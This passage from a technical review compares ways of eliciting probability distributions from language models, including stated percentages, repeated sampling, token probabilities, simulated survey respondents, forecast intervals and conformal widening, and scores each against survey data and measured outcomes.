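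In some experiments, the model can't copy the right probability from the prompt and has to work it out. In one task by Yang and Zhang, a fragment of genetic sequence fits two genes equally well, and the model has to assign it to one of them. So far 1,000 fragments belong to gene A and 1,500 to gene B, and the final counts should reflect how active the genes are, so the model should choose A with probability 1,000/2,500, or 40%. All five models worked out the 40% but then almost always chose B.

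Xiao and colleagues tested separately whether a model can recognize flips from a given coin and whether it can produce them. A program produced 100 flips for each of 11 coins, with probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Llama 3.1 70B then judged, for every set of flips and every coin, whether the flips came from that coin. It was mostly right, and it made its few mistakes where chance had produced misleading flips. When it judged flips that it had produced itself, it often rejected the coin it had been asked to imitate, except at probabilities of 0 and 1. Because the same model judged both kinds of flips, poor judgment can't explain the difference.

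These tests show that models can calculate with probabilities and compare data with them, though with limits. In Pournemat and colleagues' experiments, models reproduced frequencies from the prompt almost perfectly but had more trouble calculating conditional probabilities from them. When the prompt contained the raw observations instead, performance fell by more than 60% as the list of observations grew, largely because the models lost count.

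In all of these experiments, the right distribution is given in the prompt or follows from elementary probability theory. For a question about measles, the model has to form the distribution from what it has learned, so its stated distribution could be badly wrong even if it can copy 70/30 perfectly. The sampling results carry over more easily, with some caution. If a model answers A in all 200 calls when the prompt gives B a probability of 30%, identical answers to a forecasting question may not reflect certainty either. But forecasting questions usually ask for a best estimate, so these experiments provide no formula for turning the spread of the answers into a probability. To test whether stated distributions are any better when there is nothing to copy, researchers need measurable targets that the model can predict only from what it has learned, such as real people's answers to a survey.

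## Comparisons with measured human populations

A researcher can ask a model how Americans answered a survey question and compare its reply with the survey's results. The model can't copy the distribution of answers from the prompt, but the researcher knows it to within the survey's sampling error.

### Three formats on the same surveys

Meister and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of formats on such questions, using three datasets. They took 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American surveys by the Pew Research Center, and 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagree. For the third, they asked 346 people to rate how likely they were to read some of 235 books.

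For each question, the model had to give the answers of a particular group, such as Democrats, women or the people of one country. It stated percentages or wrote 30 answer letters in a row, or the researchers read its token probabilities for the letters. The table gives the mean total variation distance from the human answers across two kinds of prompt, one that only named the group and one that also showed how the group had answered five similar questions.

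| Model | Stated | 30 listed samples | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, fitted temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Opus (2024) | 0.226 | 0.325 | Not available | Not available |
| Claude Haiku (2024) | 0.254 | 0.309 | Not available | Not available |

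A uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability, scored 0.363. The stated distributions and the lists did better, but the unscaled token probabilities did worse. One of the Pew questions shows how this can happen. It asked how important it is to believe in God to be considered good and moral, and 54.8% of respondents chose "important" while 45.2% chose "not important". A model that puts all its probability on "important" picks the majority answer but is 0.452 away from the survey, while the uniform guess is only 0.048 away.

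The best scores are less impressive when compared with people's scores. Crowd workers who guessed the same distributions for the American surveys and the books scored 0.250, while GPT-4's stated distributions scored 0.204. Meister and colleagues consider the human score a low bar because people are known to misjudge the opinions of the other political party.

### Chance error and temperature

A list of 30 random draws would miss the target somewhat even if the model sampled perfectly. Meister and colleagues drew 30 answers from the true human distributions and got an average distance of 0.115, which they call the discretization error. We can't simply subtract it from the lists' scores, because chance errors sometimes cancel the model's own errors. For questions with four options, a rough calculation suggests that 30 random draws from GPT-4's stated distributions would score between 0.24 and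 0.29. GPT-4's lists scored 0.278, so chance could explain the whole gap between its two formats. The gap for Claude Opus is twice as large, so chance is a less likely explanation there.

This calculation may allow for too much error in the lists, because models tend to plan a list instead of drawing each entry at random. A well-planned list of 30 can come within about 0.03 of any distribution over four options. If GPT-4 planned its lists, most of its gap must have another cause.

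For the last column of the table, Meister and colleagues rescaled the token probabilities as in their coin test, using the temperature that brought them closest to the human answers for each dataset and kind of prompt. This halved GPT-4's distance from the human answers, so its token probabilities were about as good as its lists. Rescaling never changes the order of the options, so GPT-4's original token probabilities must have ranked the answers reasonably well but been far too concentrated. As with the coin, this correction is only possible when the true answers are known.

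Temperature scaling barely helped Llama, but the fit looks faulty. A very high temperature makes all options with any probability equally likely, so the best temperature should normally do at least as well as the uniform guess. On the cross-country questions, Llama's scaled probabilities (0.491) did worse than its unscaled ones (0.455). The best temperature for those answers can't do worse than no scaling, because a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The table therefore doesn't establish that Llama's token probabilities can't be corrected.

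### Simulated respondents

Researchers who use models in place of survey participants usually simulate people one at a time. Each prompt describes a person, the model answers as that person, and the researcher counts the answers over many calls. This is repeated sampling with a different prompt for each draw.

Jang and colleagues compared this method with stated distributions on 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answer scales. In the simulation, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 people, whose race, sex, age, education, income and party followed their joint distribution in a Pew survey. For the stated distributions, they called GPT-4o once per question and gave it no descriptions of people.

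The simulated answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real ones, compared with 0.22 for the stated distributions. A random sample of 100 real respondents would be off by no more than about 0.08 on average, so the simulation's error doesn't come from too few calls.

The simulated people might have differed from those who answered a particular question, so Jang and colleagues drew 100 actual respondents to each question, using the survey's weights, and gave GPT-4o their attributes. The distance was 0.48, so matching the demographics didn't help. Three smaller open-weight models also did better with stated distributions, with distances of 0.24 to 0.29 compared with 0.44 to 0.53 for simulated respondents.

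On the 25 questions where GPT-4o's stated distributions were worst, they still had smaller errors than the simulated respondents did (0.34 against 0.49). This is evidence that the advantage of stated distributions is not limited to questions the model knows well. The evidence is stronger because choosing the questions by the errors of the stated distributions puts that format at a disadvantage.

Jang and colleagues also took 20 questions, described five people for each, and sent GPT-4o each of the 100 resulting prompts 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of the prompts, and gave one answer in more than 90% of the calls for 80 of them.

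These fixed answers depended on the prompt's layout. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description from call to call, the distance from the survey fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Random changes to spacing, punctuation and the prompt's opening words had almost no effect. The varied prompts also reproduced the real differences between Democrats and Republicans better, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, so the added variation wasn't just noise.

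### Knowing more about each person

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares stated and simulated distributions on nine tasks. Three tasks concern moves in economic games, three concern answers to a personality test, and three ask for people's personality scores or ages. In the simulations, the model usually predicts each person's behavior from information about that person, and the researchers pool the predictions. For a stated distribution, the model answers one question about the whole population. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation distance, it increases with how far probability is misplaced along the scale.

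The simplest task gives the model the rules of a game and asks for its first move, without describing any player. On a scale from 0 to 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated distributions differed from the distribution of human moves by 5.4 points on average, and its simulated ones by 21.3. Stated distributions were closer than simulated ones for all 13 general-purpose models tested in both formats. In the dictator game, where a player divides money with someone else, nine of those models had the same simulated distance, 25.8 points, which would happen if all nine made the same move in every call.

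The personality test allows a more detailed comparison because its three tasks give the model different amounts of information about each person. The test has 50 statements that people rate on a five-point scale. Each cell in the table lists the distance for the simulated distribution, then the distance for the stated one, both in points on that scale.

| Model | Given demographics | Given earlier answers | Given the other 49 answers |
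| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73; 0.36 | 0.48; 0.38 | 0.34; 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.88; 0.39 | 0.46; 0.41 | 0.40; 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75; 0.41 | 0.46; 0.41 | 0.36; 0.44 |
| Centaur-70B | 0.43; 0.78 | 0.48; 0.77 | 0.49; 0.87 |

Stated distributions were closer to the human data than simulated ones for all 13 general-purpose models when the simulation prompts gave only demographics. Simulation was closer for 12 of the models when the prompts gave a person's other 49 answers. Chance alone produces a distance of about 0.26 in samples of this size, so Claude Opus 5's 0.34 is close to the best possible score. Simulation was also closer for 11 of the 13 models when they predicted people's ages from their personality scores. The stated distributions changed little across the three tasks because their prompts ask about the population rather than individuals.

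Centaur-70B, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, is the clearest exception to the advantage of stating distributions. On all nine tasks, its simulated distributions were closer to the human ones than its stated distributions were. *BehaviorBench* describes this as a general tendency of behavior-trained models, but its tables show that for each of the other three it tested in both formats, the stated distributions were closer on four to six of the nine tasks.

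Centaur's training may explain the difference. Its examples include many people who faced the same choice and decided differently, so training favored spreading probability over several answers. On average, the standard deviation of its simulated answers was 0.93 times that of human answers, compared with 0.53 to 0.70 times for the leading general-purpose models. But Centaur's stated distributions were the worst of any model's overall, so its training may have made it worse at describing a population in percentages.

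### One destination or many

The widest gap between formats comes from the study of 300 airports by Huang, Diggans and colleagues. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to name one destination for a traveler leaving from Indianapolis. It named Chicago O'Hare in all 300 calls at a temperature of 0.2. At 1, it named O'Hare in 97% of 300 calls and Chicago Midway in the rest. The distributions the model stated at the same temperatures contained 34 or 35 destinations. According to the paper's text, a single call produced this variety, but the table counts the destinations over about 20 calls. In the main experiment, the first call for Indianapolis listed 19 destinations.

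The study has no data on where people actually flew, so it can't show that the stated distributions are better. Its results also give reason for caution about them, because the versions of Llama with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters agreed on the most likely destination for only 6 of 20 traveler profiles. Where they disagreed, at least one was wrong about the most popular destination, even if its percentages looked plausible.

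### Frequencies and individuals

A stated distribution in these experiments estimates how often people give each answer, whereas a simulated respondent imitates one person, so the two formats may measure different things. The variation in a survey can come entirely from differences between people. Someone who firmly supports a law would say so in 50 interviews out of 50, so a simulated person who always gives the same answer isn't necessarily wrong.

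Many Americans of the same race, sex, age, education, income and party disagree about the law. Suppose 70% of one half of a population supports it and 60% of the other half does, so total support is 65%. If a model gives every simulated person the most likely answer for their half, simulated support is 100%, which is 35 points too high even though each answer is the best available guess.

The same loss appears in the standard formula for the variance of the answers Y, given a description X of each person:

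Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The first term comes from differences between the average answers of people with different descriptions, and the second from disagreement among people with the same description. A model that gives one fixed answer per description leaves out the second term. If the description includes 49 other answers to the same test, less disagreement remains, so the loss is smaller. This would explain why simulation caught up in the personality test.

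Predictions from conventional statistical models also vary less than people's real answers. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three language models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans from six attributes, and fitted an ordinary regression model to the same data. On whether vaccines are safe, the variance of the regression's predictions was 0.71 times that of the real answers. Some narrowing is therefore normal when a method predicts one answer per person. GPT-5.4-mini's predictions were much narrower, at 0.26 times the real variance.

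Simulated answers can also be too spread out. The variance of Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions was 1.64 times that of the real answers, because it predicted that 34% of the respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did. All three models almost never predicted the neutral answer, which 26% of people gave. If about a quarter of every group is neutral, that answer may never be the most likely one for anyone, so a method that always picks the most likely answer would never predict it.

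Huang and Lee also found that better predictions of individuals' answers don't guarantee a more accurate overall distribution. On another question, about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, a more formal prompt raised Claude's agreement with the respondents' own answers but moved its overall distribution further from theirs.

### Which findings survive

Repeated answers from one simulated person aren't by themselves evidence of an error, so Jang and colleagues' finding that 57 of 100 combinations always produced the same answer is weaker than it first appears. Their result with reordered options is stronger evidence, because a firm opinion shouldn't depend on which option comes first. The order of options also affects people's survey answers to some extent, but GPT-4o's answers barely varied until the prompt changed.

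Pooling the answers of 100 simulated respondents estimated the population less accurately than a stated distribution did, and it took far more calls. This is still a valid criticism of the method, since people who use it usually want to estimate the population. The result doesn't show that GPT-4o misjudged the individuals, because correctly guessing the most likely answer for each description could also produce an inaccurate total.

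The objection is weaker against Meister and colleagues' comparison of stated distributions and lists, because both formats elicit the same group's answers. Stated distributions therefore still have an advantage, which is clearest for Claude Opus and Llama. The token probabilities in the study are more ambiguous, because a prompt such as "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats" could mean a random member's answer or the group's typical one. If the model gives the typical answer, a high probability on one letter is appropriate. The improvement from scaling suggests that GPT-4 had more information about the minority answers than its raw token probabilities showed.

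The airport experiment isn't evidence about accuracy, because a model asked for one destination can reasonably name the most likely one every time, as in the election example.

Published survey results may also favor the stated format. Pollsters report percentages, which a model could remember and repeat when asked for percentages but not use when it plays a person. This is less of a concern for the book ratings, which Meister and colleagues collected for the study, but the scores in the table average all three datasets. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* adopted stated distributions because of Meister and colleagues' findings, and it shows that the quality of these distributions varies between populations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt. An advantage measured on American polls may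 therefore be smaller elsewhere.

A fairer comparison would keep the descriptions of people and change only the format. The prompt would describe a person's six attributes and ask what percentage of people with those attributes give each answer. The researcher would then average the replies over the simulated population:

P(y) = Σₓ w(x) P(y | x),

where w(x) is the share of the population with description x. If this average came close to the survey while the pooled single answers did not, the loss would come from asking for one answer per person. If the average also missed, the model would be misjudging how the attributes relate to opinions. Jang and colleagues' stated distributions leave the people out altogether, so their advantage combines the effects of both changes.

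Even a perfect score on such tests wouldn't show that a stated distribution expresses the model's uncertainty. A model could be almost certain that 55% of Americans gave one answer and 45% the other. Its 55/45 split would then describe disagreement among people, and its uncertainty would be about the 55% figure, which it might place between 53% and 57%. By contrast, next year's number of measles cases has only one true value, so a distribution over it has to express uncertainty.

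## Numerical estimates and forecasts scored against the truth

When a question has one true answer, a proper score can show which format gave the better distribution. The answer may not be known yet, like next year's number of measles cases, or researchers may know it and keep it from the model. Researchers can tell little about a 90% interval from a single answer, so they pool scores from hundreds of questions.

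### Orders of magnitude

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) compared stated intervals with token probabilities on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that hardly anyone has measured. Its benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 questions for fitting adjustments and 500 for testing. Each answer is a whole power of ten, given as its exponent. For example, covering Pennsylvania with pennies would take about 10^13 of them, so the correct answer is 13.

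To state an interval, the model can reason briefly before giving two whole numbers, L and U, for a range from 10^L to 10^U. When the interval comes from token probabilities, the model answers with a single whole number. The researchers rescale the probabilities of the most likely first tokens to sum to 1, then collect numbers, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passes the requested level. The interval runs from the smallest number collected to the largest. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, the only one of the three main models whose interface returned enough token probabilities.

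| Requested level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated | Interval score, token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.89 | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Token probabilities gave better coverage at every level but a worse interval score at 90% (lower is better), probably because their intervals were so wide. Widths and misses are measured in powers of ten, and the score multiplies misses by 2/α, which is 20 at the 90% level and 40 at 95%. If widths and misses were about the same at both levels, the 19.4 difference between the token-probability scores at 90% and 95% would be 20 times the average miss, so the average miss would be about 1 and the average width about 14 powers of ten. The same calculation gives a width below 1 for the stated intervals. These figures are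 rough (the 90% and 99% scores together give widths of 16 and 5), but they suggest that the token-probability intervals contained more true values because they were enormous, as a single stray 40 in the collection stretches an interval to 10^40.

The formats also differed in more than how the model expressed its uncertainty, because it could reason before stating an interval but not before giving the single number. Epstein and colleagues describe fitting a temperature for the token probabilities on the training questions, but they also list the lack of a calibration set as an advantage of the method, so it is unclear whether the coverage in the table includes that correction. And if the model writes a minus sign as a separate token, the first token is the same for 10^−1 and 10^−20.

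For quantities that take more than one token, *Learning to Shift Numeric Predictive Densities for Uncertainty-Aware LLM Agents* writes out a grid of numbers and reads the probability Qwen3.5-9B assigns to each. Estimates with wider distributions usually had larger errors, but the probabilities weren't calibrated. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) instead trains a small predictor on a language model's internal activity to estimate the quantiles of that model's samples.

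### The perception tunnel

GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the true value about equally often whether the prompt asked for 90% or 99% intervals. Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call the perception tunnel. They suppose that the model has inferred a distribution F for the answer, but that each call uses only a slice of F, containing a share β of the probability, as if it were the whole distribution. The slice runs from the quantile at level I to the quantile at level I + β, where I is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 − β.

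When the prompt requests an interval with probability 1 − α, the model cuts a share α/2 off each end of the slice. The ends of the interval therefore satisfy

F(L) = I + βα/2 and F(U) = I + β(1 − α/2).

The interval contains the difference between these two, which is β(1 − α). If F itself is calibrated, this is also the expected coverage.

If the tunnel explanation is right, dividing the three coverages in the table by 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 should give the same β each time. The results are 0.70, 0.62 and 0.65. The best single value, about 0.65, predicts coverages of 0.59, 0.62 and 0.65, while the observed ones were 0.63, 0.59 and 0.64. With 500 questions, each observed coverage has a standard error of about 0.02, so the mismatch could be chance. But it fits slightly better to suppose, more simply, that the model gives much the same interval whatever level the prompt requests, and that this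 interval contains the truth about 62% of the time. The three levels are too close together to decide between the two explanations. Asking for 50% intervals would help, because the tunnel explanation predicts a coverage of 0.33 and the simpler one predicts 0.62.

If the hypothesis is right, repeated calls can recover the missing tails. Because I varies from call to call, F(L) is spread evenly between βα/2 and βα/2 + (1 − β). The α/2 quantile of these values is

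βα/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2.

As a user collects more intervals, the α/2 quantile of the lower ends therefore approaches the α/2 quantile of F, whatever β is. Likewise, the 1 − α/2 quantile of the upper ends approaches the 1 − α/2 quantile of F.

The earlier forecaster with a lognormal belief about measles cases has a 90% interval of 44 to 228. With β = 0.65, a typical call would return 67 to 150. Over many calls, the lower ends would run from 40 to 86, and their 5% quantile would be 44. Averaging the lower ends wouldn't recover that value, because the average would stay near 67. With 100 calls, the level of the estimated 5% quantile would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. (That figure uses the usual variance formula for sample quantiles, which contains the square of 1 − β. The paper's formula has 1 − β unsquared, which would make the error 1.3 points.) A 99% interval would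 take several hundred calls, because it requires the 0.5% quantile.

Epstein and colleagues prove that the method works under their assumptions but report no experiment with repeated intervals. The method depends on the slice moving between calls. When Jang and colleagues queried GPT-4o repeatedly, it returned the same answer each time. A model that did this with intervals would return the same narrow interval a hundred times.

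Their appendix suggests a related cause that doesn't require slices. As described earlier, the reasoning R that a model writes first largely fixes its answer Y. On average, it reduces the uncertainty of the answer by

H(Y) − E[H(Y | R)],

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. An interval that the model derives from one line of reasoning leaves out the answers that other lines would have reached. Pooling answers from many separately written lines of reasoning would bring that part of the spread back.

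### Changing the requested level

Models' intervals are also too narrow on news questions, but by less. Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models on the 1,000 questions of QuantSightBench and let them search a collection of news articles. None reached the requested 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest, 61.5%.

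GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also gave 80% and 95% intervals. On these questions, all three widened their intervals when the prompt requested a higher level, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew with the level. A fixed β would also produce this pattern. The shortfall would be (1 − β)(1 − α), which rises from 16 points at the 80% level to 19 at 95% if β is 0.8.

In another test, Qin and Andriushchenko left the confidence level out of the prompt. GPT-5.4's intervals then contained the true value 68.2% of the time, compared with 75.3% when the prompt specified 90%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 67.0% and 73.6%. The interval scores were also much worse without a level, but this comparison is harder to interpret. A range with no stated probability can't be overconfident, and a penalty designed for 90% intervals lowers a model's score if it interpreted the request as asking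 for a likely range. A user who asks a chatbot for a range without specifying a level should probably not expect it to contain the truth more than about two thirds of the time.

All 11 models gave wider intervals on questions where they made larger errors, which would mean that the width is informative even when the stated confidence level is wrong. However, Qin and Andriushchenko divide both the width and the error by the true value. A true value near zero makes both ratios large, so some of the relationship would appear even if widths and errors were unrelated. A similar problem affects their finding that coverage falls from above 80% for values between 1 and 10 to below 65% for most models when values exceed 100,000, because questions with very large outcomes disproportionately include ones whose outcomes were larger than anyone expected.

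Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found far lower coverage. They asked 11 models for 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs, each with a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 9.5%. More reasoning didn't consistently improve coverage, whereas on QuantSightBench it raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%.

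Part of this low coverage may come from the prompt's wording, which asked for "a 95% confidence interval" around a survey figure. In survey reports, that phrase usually refers only to sampling error, which is about two percentage points either way for a few thousand respondents. A model that imitates such reports will give a narrow interval however little it knows about the figure. Asking for a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true figure would test this. Some questions were also vague. One asked what percentage of people from Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without giving a cutoff.

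### The newest models

Late-2026 models do better, at least on one kind of question. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to forecast the results, which became public only after the models' training data ended. Vivalt prompted the models for a mean and several quantiles, with instructions to allow for both their uncertainty about the effect and the study's sampling error. The range from the 10% to the 90% quantile should contain 80% of the results. It contained between 74.7% and 82.9% for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but only 65.3% for the older GPT-5.1.

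These forecasts were also accurate. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations from the reported effect, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that always used the average effect in the other papers. Forecasts with wider intervals tended to have larger errors. This is better evidence that a model's interval width reflects its uncertainty than the QuantSightBench result is, because Vivalt measures errors in standard deviations of the outcome and doesn't divide them by the true effect.

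Coverage at or above the requested level also conflicts with a general perception tunnel, because β can't be greater than 1. These models may no longer have the problem, or the instruction to include sampling error may have widened their intervals. GPT-5.1's low coverage under a similar prompt favors the first explanation, although GPT-5.1 ran at a lower reasoning setting than the others. GPT-6 Astra's effective sample is also smaller than its 862 forecasts, because they concern 21 papers and one surprising experiment can put dozens of results outside their intervals together.

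### Correcting intervals afterwards

If intervals are too narrow in a predictable way, a user can widen them. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing by how much. It requires n calibration questions with known answers. For each one, the user computes

s = max(L − y, y − U),

the distance by which the true value y falls outside the interval (negative if it falls inside). The user then sorts these distances, takes the one at rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, and moves both ends of every new interval outward by that amount. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest distance is 3 powers of ten, every new interval grows by 3 powers of ten at each end.

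The method works if the questions are exchangeable, meaning that the new question could equally well have been any of the calibration questions. The new question's distance is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the probability that this distance is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration distance is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This argument does not depend on how the model produced the interval, so the method applies to every format.

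In FermiEval, conformal adjustment brought every model's coverage close to the requested level. It lowered the interval score for GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals from 27.9 to 20.8 at the 90% level and from 237.6 to 109.0 at 99%. Epstein and colleagues didn't adjust the token-probability intervals this way. Comparing the formats after adjustment would have been useful, since adjustment removes a constant error in width and leaves the more interesting question of which format gives wider intervals on harder questions.

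Hobor and colleagues used a version that widens each interval in proportion to its original width. Their new intervals are

ŷ ± q(u − l),

where ŷ is the model's estimate and u − l is the width of its stated interval. The factor q, which they choose from calibration questions, was typically between 2 and 5. They describe this as widening the intervals two to five times. By their formula, though, q multiplies the full width on each side, so the new intervals are four to ten times as wide. If the model says 20% with an interval from 18% to 22%, a q of 3 turns this into 8% to 32%. The corrected range is honest about how often it will be wrong, but it may be too wide to help with a decision.

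High levels also require many calibration questions. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for each combination of model and subject. With 15, even the largest calibration distance guarantees only 15/16, or 93.75%, short of their 95% target. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 questions, and a 99% guarantee at least 99. Each new model, subject or prompt needs its own set, because changing the format changes the errors that the adjustment is supposed to correct.

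The guarantee covers only the average over all questions. An adjusted set of 90% intervals may contain the truth 99% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) shows the same problem across locations. The adjustment improved coverage at the vast majority of them, but a good global average can hide regions with poor coverage.

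The guarantee also fails if conditions change between calibration and use. *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026), which uses conventional statistical models to forecast university intake, calibrated 90% intervals on 2024 data. They covered 89.3% of outcomes in 2024 but 74.6% in 2025, after the rules changed. The intervals had also become narrower, because the previous year had been unusually calm. If a health ministry calibrated intervals for measles cases in quiet years, they would probably fail in the same way in the first year of a large outbreak, when the ministry needs them most.

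### Three ways to state a distribution

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compares different forms of stated distributions with each other, whereas FermiEval compares a stated distribution with token probabilities. The benchmark has 178 statistics from data on health, jobs and company finance, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The conditions that define each group were chosen at random, so few of the exact figures are likely to appear in the training texts.

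Researchers asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for a distribution in three ways: by its parameters, by its 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles, and by its mean and standard deviation. They found no consequential difference between the three formats in error, calibration, CRPS or the width of the distributions.

The design may hide a difference, though. In all three formats, the model also had to choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution. Each has only two parameters, so fitting one to five stated quantiles discards most of what makes the reply distinctive. Suppose a model gives 44, 100 and 500 as its 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for measles cases, to allow for a large outbreak. In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the 95% quantile to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 5% quantile, but in this reply the ratios are 5 and 2.3. The closest lognormal on a log scale has quantiles of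 39, 130 and 438. The fit raises the median by 30% and lowers the 95% quantile, and the result looks much like what a model would give if asked for lognormal parameters directly.

The prompts were also more alike than their names suggest. The prompt for parameters required the model to explain what its parameters meant in terms of medians, quantiles and intervals, so the model may have worked from quantiles there too. The prompt for a mean and standard deviation defined the mean as the "most likely value", which is the mode. In the earlier lognormal example, the mode is 78 and the mean is 113. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice between these three prompts matters little when the user wants a standard two-parameter distribution, but it doesn't show whether freely stated quantiles would match bins or samples.

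*Had Enough of Experts?*, an earlier study by Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues, has a similar limitation in that it measures the effect of mentioning a format more than the effect of using one. The researchers asked models for distributions of typical effect sizes in psychology, with and without mentioning SHELF, a set of procedures for interviewing human experts. In one, experts place chips in bins, and in another they give quartiles. Whatever procedure the prompt mentioned, the model's final answer was a named distribution with parameters. Some models gave heavier tails when the prompt mentioned SHELF, but they did the same when told to play an expert or imagine a conference of experts.

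### From percentiles to a full curve

Forecasting tournaments score the whole probability curve, so they avoid fixed families of distributions. In AI bot tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a bot can prompt a model for a list of percentiles and use a program to turn them into a cumulative curve. The simplest program joins the points with straight lines. The best-placed open-source bot in the spring 2026 tournament used PCHIP, which joins them with a smooth curve that never decreases. The winning bot could also add a spike of probability at a single value.

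These choices affect the score even if the model's reply stays the same. Metaculus scores a numerical forecast by the logarithm of its density at the true value. In the first measles table, the quantiles put 25% of the probability between 550 and 900 cases and another 25% between 900 and 1,500. If straight lines join the quantiles, the density is 0.071% per case just below 900 and 0.042% just above. Nothing in the model's reply indicates this sudden drop of about 40% at the median, and a smooth curve would not have it.

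Forecasting bots often ask a model several times or use several models, and the way they combine the answers affects the width of the final distribution. Metaculus pools a team's numerical forecasts by averaging the distributions. Suppose one forecast is centered on 100 cases and another on 200, each with a standard deviation of 10. The averaged distribution has two peaks and a standard deviation of 51. Averaging the quantiles instead would give one peak at 150 and a standard deviation of 10, with almost no probability near either original center. Averaging distributions keeps the disagreement between forecasts as uncertainty, which helps if each one is too narrow.

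Models can also give unusable forecasts when the prompt omits the range of permitted answers. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's own bots used a prompt that didn't mention the question's upper and lower bounds. Some models put nearly all their probability outside this range, and the platform rejected those forecasts, so the worst numerical replies went unscored. Even so, a team of the best bots scored 23.2 points below a team of professional forecasters on 21 numerical questions. In spring 2026, the bot team scored 3.5 points above the professionals, also on 21 numerical questions. Better models probably account for much of the improvement, but bot makers had also improved how they handled numbers. Metaculus advises against relying on such small samples.

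Scoring the whole curve instead of one point on it can reverse the ranking of models. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked about 30 models for five quantiles, joined them with straight lines and computed the CRPS. One test used weekly measles counts from American states between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. The models saw the first 12 weeks of each of 1,339 outbreak seasons as plain numbers. Models with higher general capability did better on forecasts two weeks ahead (a rank correlation of 0.64) but worse at 20 weeks (−0.41). Their performance did not decline this way on a Brier score for whether the count would pass a single threshold. In forecasts from a simulated strategy game, more capable models had worse CRPS values but better Brier scores.

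The 90% quantile caused most of the loss. More capable models detected exponential growth and extended it further, so their upper quantiles were far too high when the outbreak ended. The pinball loss measures the cost for one quantile. For a stated value q at level τ, it is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise.

Suppose one model gives the quantiles in the first measles table, which end with a 90% quantile of 2,600, and another gives the same quantiles except that its 90% quantile is 26,000. Both imply a 78% chance of more than 500 cases, so they get the same Brier score at that threshold. But if the true number is 1,000, the pinball loss for the 90% quantile is 0.1 × 1,600 = 160 for the first model and 2,500 for the second. A user who turns the quantiles into a single threshold probability is likewise protected from errors in the tail, but can't detect them.

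Widening the interval would make this error worse, because the upper end is already too high. In the measles test, it helped to mention in the prompt that the numbers described a communicable disease, which changed the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08 among 23 models. But models didn't always use what they knew when giving quantiles. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, then followed the trend anyway and gave medians about seven million times too high. Merrill and colleagues report that the decline with capability persists across elicitation formats, so the quantile format is probably not its main cause.

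### Asking about the evidence instead

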